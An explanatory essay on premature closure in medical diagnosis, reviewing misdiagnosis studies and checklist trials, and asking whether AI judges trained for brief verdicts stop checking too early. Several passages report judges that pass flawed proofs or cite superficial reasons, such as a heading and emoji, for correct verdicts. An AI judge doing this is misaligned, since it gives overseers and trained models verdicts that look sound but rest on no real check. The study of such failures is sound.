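# Premature closure in AI judges trained to reason briefly

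## What is premature closure, and how could an AI judge show it?

Premature closure is an error in medical diagnosis in which a doctor settles on a conclusion before checking it and the alternatives against the available evidence. Researchers have studied it as a source of misdiagnosis for more than twenty years and have proposed checklists and other working habits to prevent it.

AI judges seem open to the same error. An AI judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work and returns a verdict, such as whether a proof is valid. Developers often train these judges with a reward that depends only on whether the verdict is right. They also have a reason to keep the reasoning short, because longer reasoning costs more. The hypothesis is that this training teaches AI judges to stop checking too early, so they pass work that has a serious flaw. This may be only partly true.

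### The error in medicine

*Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a 61-year-old man who went to his doctor after a month of burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor found normal pulses, diagnosed peripheral neuropathy (damage to the nerves of the limbs) and referred him to a podiatrist. Over two months the man came back four times and went to urgent care twice. The clinicians repeated the diagnosis each time, and none recorded a full examination of the leg. When he reached an emergency department, the lower leg was dusky and the staff could feel no pulse in it. A scan showed a completely blocked artery in the thigh. Surgeons bypassed the blockage, but infections followed, and he lost the leg above the knee.

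Etchells considers the first misstep to be leaving arterial disease off the list of possibilities, although about 15% of primary care patients with foot pain have it. This is an example of premature closure, which *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) defines as a failure to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. The paper found it to be the most common single cause in 100 misdiagnoses. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013) emphasizes the evidence, defining premature closure as picking a final diagnosis before processing enough information. The two definitions are mostly equivalent in practice, because weighing a rival diagnosis means going back to the findings.

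People often confuse premature closure with anchoring, a related error that means sticking to a first impression even as new evidence comes in. In the foot case, the doctor closed prematurely at the first visit, then anchored on the diagnosis of neuropathy during the six return visits. By then the pain was getting worse and stayed on one side, whereas neuropathy usually affects both feet.

Premature closure can also happen after the first impression. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a 44-year-old man with masses in his brain and a biopsy that pointed to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Vasculitis was a reasonable working diagnosis. The patient then felt better on steroids, and his doctors came to treat the diagnosis as certain, although steroids also relieve the swelling around a brain tumour. They kept the diagnosis even as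 repeated scans showed the masses growing. A second biopsy found an aggressive brain cancer.

Lack of knowledge is also different from premature closure. A doctor who never learned that a blocked artery can cause burning pain in the foot will not think of it, however long they spend on the case. Teaching would help that doctor, but advice to slow down would not. A patient's chart looks much the same whether the doctor lacked the knowledge or stopped thinking too soon, since it shows only that nobody considered arterial disease. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* found that faulty knowledge was an uncommon cause of error. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* found far more of it among students, and suggests that the earlier study may have classified some knowledge gaps as premature closure because it had less detail on how the doctors had reasoned. The same difficulty arises with AI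 judges, whose misses can also have more than one cause.

### What an AI judge does

An AI judge assesses a piece of work according to a set of instructions. Its verdict may be accept or reject, a score, or a preference between two answers. Most current judges write before they decide. All the text a model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, and the reasons it states for the verdict are its rationale. A disqualifying flaw is a single defect that means the work should fail whatever its other merits, such as an invalid step in a proof or a fatal drug dose in an otherwise sensible treatment plan.

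Developers use judges at nearly every stage of building a model. Judges score answers on benchmarks, pick the best of several candidates and filter training data. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that monitor the actions of AI agents. Judges also supply rewards for training other models, and a judge that writes out its reasons before giving a reward is called a generative reward model.

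One judge can serve in two of these roles. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark answers on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and again during training, where an answer earned 1 if the judge called it correct and 0 otherwise. The paper warns that a weaker judge may pass long, wrong answers and so mislead the model in training. A missed flaw can therefore matter more in training, where the other model learns to produce more work with that flaw, than on a benchmark, where it makes a score inaccurate.

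A doctor in doubt can order another test, ask another question or see the patient again next week. An AI judge usually receives all its evidence at once, so it can close prematurely only by leaving some of that evidence unexamined. *NavHarness* (2026), a system for robot navigation, has a typical set-up. When the robot proposes to stop, a judge receives the goal, a map, camera views and a record of the task, and it cannot gather more evidence.

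This difference also limits which research applies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five language models medical multiple-choice questions from which the correct option was missing. The models could abstain, but on average they picked an option about 70% of the time. Handler and colleagues define premature closure as committing to an answer when the information does not support one, and the remedy is to ask for more information, decline to answer or refer the patient onward. A judge with a complete proof already has the information it needs. Its situation is closer to that of the 58 medical students whom Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested on written cases in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. The students had every finding on the screen and no tests to order. A misleading detail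 at the start of a case still lowered their accuracy, and they spent less time per word on the text.

### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. For example, *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, used it to train judges on about 22,000 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. The judge reads the question and both answers, writes out its reasoning, and names a winner. It does this several times for each pair, and its output varies between attempts. Each attempt gets a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average rewards for that pair more likely and the others less likely.

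Suppose, for example, that the judge makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for naming the right winner and 0 for naming the wrong one. If five attempts are right, the average reward is 0.625. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.48) gives each right attempt a weight of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The weight applies to the whole attempt, including the reasoning, so if one right attempt checked everything and another guessed from the formatting, training strengthens both equally.

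That is the effect of a verdict-only reward, which depends on whether the verdict matches the label, not on the reasons given. A length penalty is an added term that lowers the reward as the reasoning trace gets longer.

Developers want short traces because long reasoning takes computing time and, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), can lead to overthinking. They can also save computing time without a length penalty. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), for example, reasons step by step only when it is uncertain.

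The labels matter too. In J1's mathematics pairs, the worse answer was always one that failed to reach the known correct result, so a judge could earn the full reward on those pairs by working out the result and checking each answer against it, without ever seeing a bad argument that reaches the right answer.

### One proof, two judges

Suppose the task is to find the largest whole number that divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and to prove it. A model hands in this:

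1. An odd number has the form n = 2k + 1.
2. So n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. This number is divisible by 4. It is also even, so it is divisible by 2, and therefore by 4 × 2 = 8.
4. For n = 3 the value is exactly 8, so no larger number works. The answer is 8.

One judge accepts the proof because its answer, 8, matches the reference answer and the algebra looks clean. Another judge checks each line and rejects the proof at line 3, which infers that a number is divisible by 8 because it is divisible by 4 and by 2. That inference is invalid, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 2 but not by 8. (A sound proof would observe that k and k + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is even and supplies the missing factor of 2.) The judge that accepted the proof may well know about 12. If it gives the right answer when someone asks about line 3 alone, it did not accept the proof out of ignorance.

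Whether accepting was an error depends on the judge's instructions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes a grading prompt under which the judge evaluates only whether the final answer is correct. The quick judge did what that prompt required, and it closed prematurely only if it was supposed to assess the proof.

A judge could also read line 3 and pass it anyway. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, contains a derivation that moves from two facts to a conclusion without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to the judges filling in the missing rule themselves. A judge that did this with the proof above would be too generous, but it would not have stopped early.

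A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the judge checked anything. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose between two sets of advertising slogans with a 100-character limit. Both models chose the set that human experts preferred. o3 cited the fact that one set broke the limit and the other kept to it. o3-mini credited the winning set for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and its emoji. If the heading had been false, those reasons would not have revealed the error.

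Premature closure has to be measured separately from trace length, because a model can settle on an answer early and keep writing. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) took questions about images that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered wrongly, and measured which option the model favoured at several points in its reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the model already favoured the wrong option by the midpoint and continued to favour it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes the text that follows such a commitment as advocacy for a fixed answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that traces with an early commitment also contain more reasoning flaws. These models were solving problems, not judging other models' work, so the figures can't be applied directly to judges.

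### Four claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis is really a chain of four claims.

1. AI judges miss disqualifying flaws. The LogicGraph derivation shows that it can happen, but a single example says little about how often. The figure to look for is the true negative rate, the share of flawed work that a judge rejects. If today's judges reject nearly all of it, there is not much left to explain.

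2. Shorter reasoning makes judges miss more. This could be false even if judges miss a great deal, because a judge that lacks the knowledge, or that repairs gaps as it reads, will not improve by writing more. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement, although it measured how consistent the verdicts were and not how many flaws the judges caught.

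3. Training for verdicts and brevity produces that kind of reasoning. Here the early signs conflict. Wang and colleagues saw judges' reasons drift away from human reasons under a verdict-only reward. Whitehouse and colleagues, who also rewarded verdicts, saw their judges learn to set out criteria, write reference answers of their own and re-check the work. And when the researchers behind *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) added a length penalty while training a small model to spot flaws in stories, it balanced performance and efficiency "surprisingly well".

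4. The error resembles the doctor's closely enough for medical remedies to carry over. Medicine itself has not settled what the error is. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, argues that premature closure is a convenient label for the way a doctor reaches a wrong diagnosis, and not something that comes before the mistake and causes it. If so, a judge could share the label and little else. The remedies also need some translation. Etchells suggests that doctors ask themselves "What else could it be?", and for a patient with foot pain that question has a list of answers. For a proof the only rival to "valid" is "invalid somewhere", and to find out where, the judge has to read the lines. A checklist that makes it do so might well help even if the likeness to doctors is loose, so a checklist that works would not by itself show that the judge had been closing prematurely.

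## Does stopping too early cause diagnostic errors, and does haste make it worse?

Doctors who review misdiagnoses name premature closure as a cause more often than almost anything else. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers usually know that the diagnosis was wrong, and a doctor who never considered the right disease may not have known enough to think of it. The most direct experiment suggests that an early misleading clue makes people hurry through the rest of a case, but that people make much the same mistakes without hurrying. Time pressure probably lowers accuracy, but interruptions don't seem to.

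### How premature closure came to top the list

In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and medical students summaries of three cases and asked them to list each patient's problems completely and precisely. Premature closure was frequent, raters could recognise it reliably, and it seemed to be as common among the physicians as among the students. Al Essa and colleagues point out that an incomplete list is an indirect measure. It shows what someone left out, but not whether they had stopped looking.

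The claim that premature closure is the most common cognitive error comes in large part from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, by Graber, Franklin and Gordon. They collected 100 errors from hospitals' quality reviews, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved an injury, and 33 of those patients died. For each case the researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and noted everything that had contributed to the error.

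In seven of the 100 cases, the researchers blamed neither the doctor nor the hospital, for example because the disease had appeared in an unusual way. In the other 93, they found 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (2010), 228 of these were problems with the system, such as poor communication, and 320 were problems with the doctor's thinking. Forty-six of the 100 cases had both kinds.

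The ranking therefore counts how often the researchers used each label. They used "premature closure" most, usually alongside several others, and the count doesn't show how many patients would have received the right diagnosis if their doctor had kept thinking. The sample was also unusual. The blog post *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005) points out that the cases came from five academic hospitals, where doctors probably had reasonable time for each patient. Doctors who see someone new every five or ten minutes might make a different mix of errors. Ely (2012), in *Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care*, later stated the finding as a general claim about medicine, calling premature closure the most common cognitive error "in practice".

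### Newer counts

A recent Swiss study avoided some of this selection by starting from ordinary patients. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) put patients admitted to the internal medicine wards of five hospitals in 2022 in random order. Two experienced internists reviewed the records until they had found at least 50 patients with a diagnostic error. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15%) had an error. In 40 of the 52, the doctors had failed to consider the right diagnosis or had considered it late, and in 26 they had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

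One of these patients arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they suspected a clot in the lungs. The patient actually had necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin, and needed emergency surgery the next morning. Marx and colleagues recorded that the doctors had failed to consider the right diagnosis, but had also misread a physical finding and failed to see how urgent the case was. On average, they recorded 6.7 factors per error.

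"Failure to consider the right diagnosis" is a wider category than premature closure. It includes cases where the doctor stopped too soon, didn't know the disease, or never received the test result that would have suggested it.

For *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023) asked 24 physicians, none of them endocrinologists, to diagnose simulated cases of hormonal disease. The software logged which test results each physician opened and for how long, and the physicians explained their diagnosis after each case. They got 52 of 111 cases wrong. The researchers assigned one main cause to each error. Premature closure was the third most common cause, with 9 errors (17%), behind mistaking one disease for a similar one (12) and missing a relevant aspect of the case (11).

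The logs help distinguish premature closure from missing knowledge. Two physicians missed the same disease, primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands make too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure. One diagnosed migraine without opening any laboratory results or scans, which the researchers called premature closure. The other looked at the laboratory results but saw no evidence of a hormonal cause, which the researchers called a lack of knowledge.

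An earlier study from the same group, *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, also used students' own explanations and gave each error a single cause. Premature closure accounted for 29 of 304 errors (10%). The Hospitalist reports a higher figure from research by Zwaan and colleagues on breathless patients, in which not giving enough consideration to a probable diagnosis contributed to an inaccurate diagnosis 23% of the time.

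Other methods give much larger numbers. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, asked 130 physicians to recall their most memorable diagnostic error and say which of ten biases had played a part. Premature closure was named by 76 physicians, second only to anchoring, with 78. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, had two assessors watch videos of junior doctors handling simulated emergencies. The assessors saw premature closure in more than three quarters of the sessions.

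| Study | What the researchers counted | Causes or biases per case | Share with premature closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic errors by medical students* | 304 wrong diagnoses by students | 1 | 10% |
| Frey and colleagues | 52 wrong diagnoses by physicians | 1 | 17% |
| Watari and colleagues | 130 errors that physicians remembered | 3.1 on average | 58.5% |
| Marx and colleagues | 52 inpatients with an error | 6.7 on average | 77% (failure or delay in considering the right diagnosis) |
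| Prakash and colleagues | 70 simulated emergencies, including correct diagnoses | 3 (median) | 78.6% |

Much of this range probably comes from how many causes each study allowed. Premature closure explained between a tenth and a sixth of the errors when researchers had to choose one cause, but it turned up in most cases when people could choose several. I am wary of any single figure for how common it is.

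### Stopping after a correct finding

Radiologists call a related problem satisfaction of search. For example, a radiologist might find a fracture on a scan and then miss a small tumour elsewhere in the same image. The radiologist is right about the fracture but stops looking too soon. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* describes the same error in medicine generally, under the name search satisficing, in which a doctor who has made one diagnosis fails to see others.

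Prakash and colleagues also looked for this error. They had doctors in their first year after medical school treat a mannequin while trained staff acted as nurses and surgeons. One of the four scenarios was an overdose of a narcotic painkiller. The assessors' questionnaire gives the example of a doctor who finds one patch of the painkiller fentanyl on the patient's skin and has to keep looking for more. The first patch already explains why the patient is barely conscious, but a second one would keep delivering the drug. The assessors saw doctors stop searching too soon in 90% of the sessions, making this the most common of the seven errors they studied.

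The study can't show that the first finding caused the doctors to stop, because it had no comparison group. A controlled experiment would give readers the same image with and without the fracture and count how often they found the tumour. If they found the tumour less often when the fracture was there, the fracture would be the cause of the extra misses.

For some AI judges, satisfaction of search may also be a closer parallel than a wrong diagnosis. A judge that has found two small mistakes in a proof already has something to report, so it could stop before reaching the invalid step.

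### The trouble with hindsight

*A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* defines hindsight bias as how knowing an outcome can distort people's view of the events before it. Anyone who reviews a misdiagnosis is susceptible to this bias. Premature closure is nearly always available as an explanation, because a doctor who made a wrong diagnosis evidently accepted it before checking enough.

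The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory labels some diagnostic errors by their possible cause, but the evidence for a label can be thin because the short incident reports don't record what the doctors were thinking. In one case, an emergency department diagnosed a urinary tract infection in a patient with abdominal pain, and the next day another hospital found a ruptured appendix. The Advisory lists this as possible premature closure. In another, doctors twice sent home a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath after diagnosing a respiratory infection, and the patient later died, apparently from a clot in the lungs. The Advisory lists this as possible anchoring. A missed clot in a patient's leg gets both labels and a third, for matching symptoms to a typical picture.

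Reviewers can disagree even about whether there was an error. The two internists in the Swiss study used a standard questionnaire and read each record in chronological order to limit hindsight. Before they discussed the cases, both saw an error in only 18 patients, and they disagreed about 48. Their kappa was 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They mostly agreed about the patients without an error, so a statistic designed for uncommon outcomes was higher, at 0.84.

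A more basic problem is that studies of errors leave out correct diagnoses. If doctors stop early just as often when they are right, we learn very little from finding that they stopped early before a mistake.

The simulated emergencies give some idea of how much this matters, because Prakash and colleagues counted successes too. The assessors saw premature closure in 55 of the 70 sessions. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 57 sessions, or 85.1%, which implies that 67 sessions had a recorded outcome and 10 of those ended in a wrong diagnosis. Even if those 10 sessions and the 3 without a recorded outcome all involved premature closure, there were at least 42 sessions in which a doctor closed prematurely and was right. Someone who reviewed only the 10 failures might have found premature closure in every one and blamed it for the errors.

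The figure of 55 may be too high, though, because one of the two questions the assessors used to score premature closure asked whether the doctor tended to anchor on a salient feature early on, which is closer to anchoring. The results link anchoring to slower diagnosis and, with weaker evidence, confirmation bias (looking only for support for a first idea) to wrong diagnoses. They don't link premature closure to either.

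### Stopping too soon or not knowing enough

*Diagnostic errors by medical students* summarises a rival explanation from Norman and colleagues. They argue that missing knowledge can be mistaken for premature closure, because a doctor who knows less has fewer diagnoses to choose from.

Some of the students' explanations fit this view well. One student saw that a culture contained acid-resistant rods, which indicate tuberculosis, but wrote that they couldn't remember which pathogen the staining indicated, and diagnosed an unspecified infection. Gaps in knowledge and in skills such as reading an x-ray accounted for 41% of the students' errors, four times the share for premature closure. Al Essa and colleagues also lean towards this explanation. They cite other experiments of theirs in which misleading details did not affect physicians who knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

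Premature closure doesn't seem to become less common as doctors learn more, though, which suggests that missing knowledge isn't its only cause. Voytovich and colleagues found it about equally often at every level of training. The students in Munich closed prematurely in 29 of 704 cases (4%), while the physicians whom Frey and colleagues tested did so in 9 of 111 (8%). This comparison is rough, since the physicians had different cases, which the researchers had picked for their difficulty. Still, if missing knowledge were the only cause, we would expect the physicians to have the lower rate. Lack of knowledge was also no more frequent a cause of error for the rare hormonal diseases than for the common ones.

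The simulation study has more direct evidence, because a senior colleague questioned the junior doctor at the end of each session. All of the participants knew how the conditions in the scenarios present, though they often had gaps in their knowledge of treatment. Many had therefore failed to consider alternatives they could have named if asked. Asking an AI judge about the one invalid step in a proof is the same kind of test.

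Both explanations can be true of the same doctor. Knowledge limits which diagnoses can come to mind, and the doctor still has to keep thinking long enough to reach them. Lack of knowledge probably plays a larger part early in a career. In the Japanese survey, physicians who described an error from their first two years after graduating were much less likely to attribute it to a cognitive bias, and residents mainly cited a lack of knowledge and experience.

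### Timing the moment of closure

Observing people while they decide avoids the hindsight problem. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* treats ending an assessment early as a visible sign of premature closure, which was the second most common bias observed in simulated care. Al Essa and colleagues went further by timing how long 58 medical students spent on each part of a case.

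Each case had three versions: one with a misleading detail at the start, one with the same detail at the end, and one without it. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis, and the misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might lead some students to conclude wrongly that the cancer had returned. Each student saw only one version of each case. One prediction was that the misleading detail would cause premature closure, so students would read the rest of the case faster. The competing prediction was that it would make them weigh two diagnoses, so they would read more slowly.

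| Misleading detail | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors that matched the detail (0 to 1) | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 seconds |
| At the start | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 seconds |

Students who met the misleading detail at the start read about 11% faster. They also sped up on the next screen, which showed the physical examination findings, as premature closure predicts. They showed no sign of weighing competing diagnoses, which would have slowed them down.

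But when the detail came at the end, the students had already read nearly the whole case, and their reading time did not differ significantly from their time without it. They still made almost as many of the errors it encouraged as when it came at the start. Their accuracy was somewhat higher than with the detail at the start, but that difference was not statistically significant either. So most of the harm seems to have come from the detail itself, and reading less carefully may have added a little. Al Essa and colleagues similarly blame the misleading information and see premature closure as a result of the confidence it creates.

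Faster reading has other possible explanations, such as confirmation bias, which could also make a student skim. The students were still in the preclinical part of their course and got only 27% of the ordinary cases right, so many probably lacked the knowledge to recover from a bad start.

### Does haste make it worse?

The same experiment can't show whether haste makes premature closure worse, because it had no unhurried group for comparison. The researchers told every student to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have made the students more prone to closing early.

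Studies comparing how long doctors take with how often they make errors have conflicting results. The physicians in the endocrinology study spent a median of 199 seconds on test results in the cases they got wrong and 250 seconds in the cases they got right. Their median confidence was 8 out of 10 in both, so they had little sense of when they needed to look again. *Diagnostic Errors*, a small study of trainees in a dental specialty in Peshawar, found no significant effect of time, and the slower trainees tended to make more errors. Neither result is much evidence about cause, because hard cases take longer and also produce more mistakes, and a trainee who doesn't know the answer may spend a long time looking for it.

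Evidence from busy settings is mixed too. Almost half of the errors in the Japanese survey happened in emergency departments, and night was the most common time. Physicians in emergency departments had about four times the odds of attributing their error to a cognitive bias, although this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 13.6). But these were the errors that physicians remembered best. In the Swiss records, 54% of the patients with an error had arrived on the night shift, compared with 59% of the others, so errors were no more common among patients who arrived at night. Weekends made no clear difference either.

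ALQahtani and colleagues put residents under time pressure in two studies, published in 2016 and 2018. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the same research group, reports that the pressure lowered diagnostic accuracy. The proposed reasons were that residents felt stressed and thought of fewer possible diagnoses. If the second reason is right, haste causes something very close to premature closure.

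Alajaji and colleagues wanted to know if interruptions do similar damage. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, a recent review, lists frequent interruptions among the conditions that make reasoning errors worse, and it seems plausible that a doctor who loses the thread would settle for the first idea. They ran three experiments:

- 42 residents diagnosed eight written cases. Half of them had to stop after 15 seconds in every other case to solve a word puzzle, and then saw the full case again. Their accuracy was 0.88 out of 2, compared with 0.91 for the residents who worked undisturbed.
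- 78 residents diagnosed eleven cases. This time the interruptions resembled real work, such as an intern asking for advice about another patient, and residents could not go back to the first half of the case. Accuracy was 0.95 with interruptions and 0.94 without. The interrupted residents took longer, at 699 seconds per case instead of 505.
- 30 residents diagnosed the same eleven cases under time pressure. Accuracy was 0.42 out of 1 with interruptions and 0.37 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

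In an earlier experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, interruptions also slowed doctors down without making them less accurate. The samples are small, and a request on a screen is less stressful than a nurse calling for help. Still, four experiments found no loss of accuracy, apparently because the interrupted doctors took more time where they could.

The third experiment put both groups under pressure, so it does not test the effect of pressure itself. The researchers created the pressure by using a display to tell every resident that they were falling behind, regardless of how fast they were working. After each case, residents saw a green bar for the cases left and a red bar for the time left, along with messages such as "Fast, but you are still behind schedule."

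The second experiment used the same cases and interruptions. Residents were asked to answer as quickly as possible, but nothing enforced this, and they took about ten minutes per case. With the bars on the screen in the third experiment, residents took 90 seconds. Average accuracy was about 48% of the maximum score in the second experiment and 40% in the third. The real gap may be wider, because the third experiment gave full marks for partly correct answers. But the experiments tested different residents, from internal medicine in one and emergency medicine in the other, and the internal medicine residents were in the middle of their exams and may have been unusually careful. Alajaji and colleagues consider performance across the experiments quite similar. At most, this is a hint that doctors can spend much less time on a case and lose only some accuracy.

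It also suggests why asking doctors to be quick could have a different effect from putting them under time pressure. A doctor who has been asked to be quick can still choose to save time on an easy case, take longer on a hard one, or ignore the request, as the residents in the second experiment apparently did. A clock that always shows the doctor running behind creates just as much pressure on difficult cases, where a second look is most useful, and it adds stress.

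A length penalty in an AI judge's training falls between the two. It applies to every case, like the red bar, but a judge could still learn to write briefly about easy work and at length about hard work if the reward for a correct verdict outweighs the penalty. Stress presumably plays no part. The larger difference is that the residents were under pressure for a single session, after years of learning to diagnose without it, whereas the judge is penalized for length over thousands of cases while it learns the job.

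## Do checklists and forced alternatives improve diagnosis?

Checklists and structured reflection improve diagnosis a little on average, though several trials found no benefit. They seem to help most in difficult cases, and when they give doctors new information or prompt them to recheck the findings. Advice to stop and consider alternatives, the most obvious remedy for premature closure, has worked poorly on its own.

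### What each tool asks of the doctor

In the earlier case, where doctors mistook a man's blocked leg artery for nerve damage, a general checklist would have given his first doctor the same questions as for any other patient. The doctor would still have had to think of arterial disease unaided. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed one such checklist in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*. Its items include "Did I obtain a complete medical history?" and a "time out" to think again. Other general checklists include the question "What else could this be?"

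A content-specific checklist is written for one symptom or test. A checklist for foot pain would list arterial disease, so the doctor would only have to recognise it as a possibility. Some content-specific checklists list steps instead of diseases. One for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, includes working out the heart rate.

Structured reflection takes the most work. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, describe the usual steps:

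1. Write down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, then go back to the case.
2. List the findings that support this diagnosis and the findings that count against it.
3. Name some alternative diagnoses and do the same for each.
4. Rank all the candidates and choose one.

In the foot case, step 2 might have been enough to raise doubts, since one-sided pain counts against neuropathy.

A forced differential diagnosis can also stop short of this, by making the doctor name alternatives without testing them against the findings.

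### General checklists

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a checklist called SLOW. Doctors using it ask themselves whether they are sure, what the data lack, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. Volunteers ranging from medical students to senior doctors diagnosed written cases online. Those who used SLOW were no more accurate than those who didn't, according to a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, even though the researchers had chosen cases that tend to induce bias, which should have given the checklist plenty to correct.

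In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017) studied 88 final-year medical students in two groups, which were not randomly assigned. They taught one group a mnemonic checklist and compared the two groups two weeks later. The checklist seemed to help at first, but in the second half of the test the median scores were 9.58 with it and 9.81 without it. The researchers suggest that the time and effort of using the checklist offset its benefit.

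Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) compared the two kinds of checklist in *Effects of the use of differential diagnosis checklist and general de-biasing checklist*. They gave 188 medical students five written cases. The students first listed their three most likely diagnoses by intuition, then answered again with each checklist. One group used the general checklist first and the other used the differential diagnosis checklist first, which helps separate the effect of each checklist from that of looking at the case again.

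AHRQ reports that the list of diagnoses improved the students' accuracy on hard cases, but the general checklist did not. On easy cases, using a checklist made the students less accurate. A student whose first idea is already right has nothing to gain from considering more diagnoses and may switch to a wrong one.

### When the list contains the answer

A list of diagnoses might help by making people think more broadly or by showing them the right answer. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) separated these explanations. In the study, 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnosed six patients with breathlessness, all played on video by the same actor. They could open the results of up to 30 tests per case.

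A control group of students gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before choosing. A third group did the same using a list of 17 possible causes, which contained the right answer for three of the six cases. The researchers warned this group that the answer might not be on the list.

| Condition | Student wrote down the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis was right | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
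|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | No list required | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Told to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Given a list without the answer | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Given a list with the answer | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

In the study by Kämmer and colleagues, only a list that included the right answer clearly improved accuracy. After adjusting for case difficulty, they estimated that it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). The estimated change was 4 points (−5 to 14) when students were told to list alternatives and −3 points (−15 to 9) when they were given a list without the answer.

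It mainly let students recognize diagnoses instead of having to recall them. They opened about the same number of test results in every condition, so it probably didn't help by making them investigate more.

Taken at face value, the averages in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment suggest that a list can be far from complete and still be useful. Accuracy was 75% when the answer was on the list and 43% when it wasn't, compared with 49% in the control group. At those rates, a list does better than the control group if it contains the answer in more than about 19% of cases, though this is a rough figure from a small experiment. Kämmer and colleagues worry that incomplete lists could do harm, since no list can include every disease. Any harm would fall on patients whose diseases the list leaves out.

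### Checklists with real patients

Between 2010 and 2013, researchers at the University of Iowa ran a pilot trial of lists like these with 14 physicians and 100 patients, in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. They randomly assigned half the physicians to use the lists. After examining a patient, these physicians read aloud a card with an average of 22 possible diagnoses for the symptom, usually in front of the patient. The card marked the diagnoses that doctors often miss and the ones that are dangerous to miss. A month later, the researchers used medical records and phone calls to check whether the original diagnosis was right.

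The average error rate was 11.2% among physicians with the cards and 17.8% among the others. With only 17 errors, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The researchers calculated that they would have needed 230 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall from 20% to 10%. The difference was larger in the emergency department, where the error rate was 19.1% with the cards and 45.0% without them. But that comparison involved three physicians in one group and two in the other, and the researchers made it only after seeing the data.

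Physicians who used the cards reported 6.5 possible diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.4 in the other group. But the card led to a corrected diagnosis for only one of the 53 patients in the checklist group. The physician had blamed that patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, and after reading the card realised that two medications were responsible. The swelling went away when the patient stopped taking them.

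One correction in 53 patients is about 2 percentage points, so reading the card can't explain most of the 6.6-point gap, even if the gap is real. The physicians may also have thought harder because they knew a checklist was coming. They already had an average of 4.3 diagnoses in mind before they read it.

### Experts and ECGs

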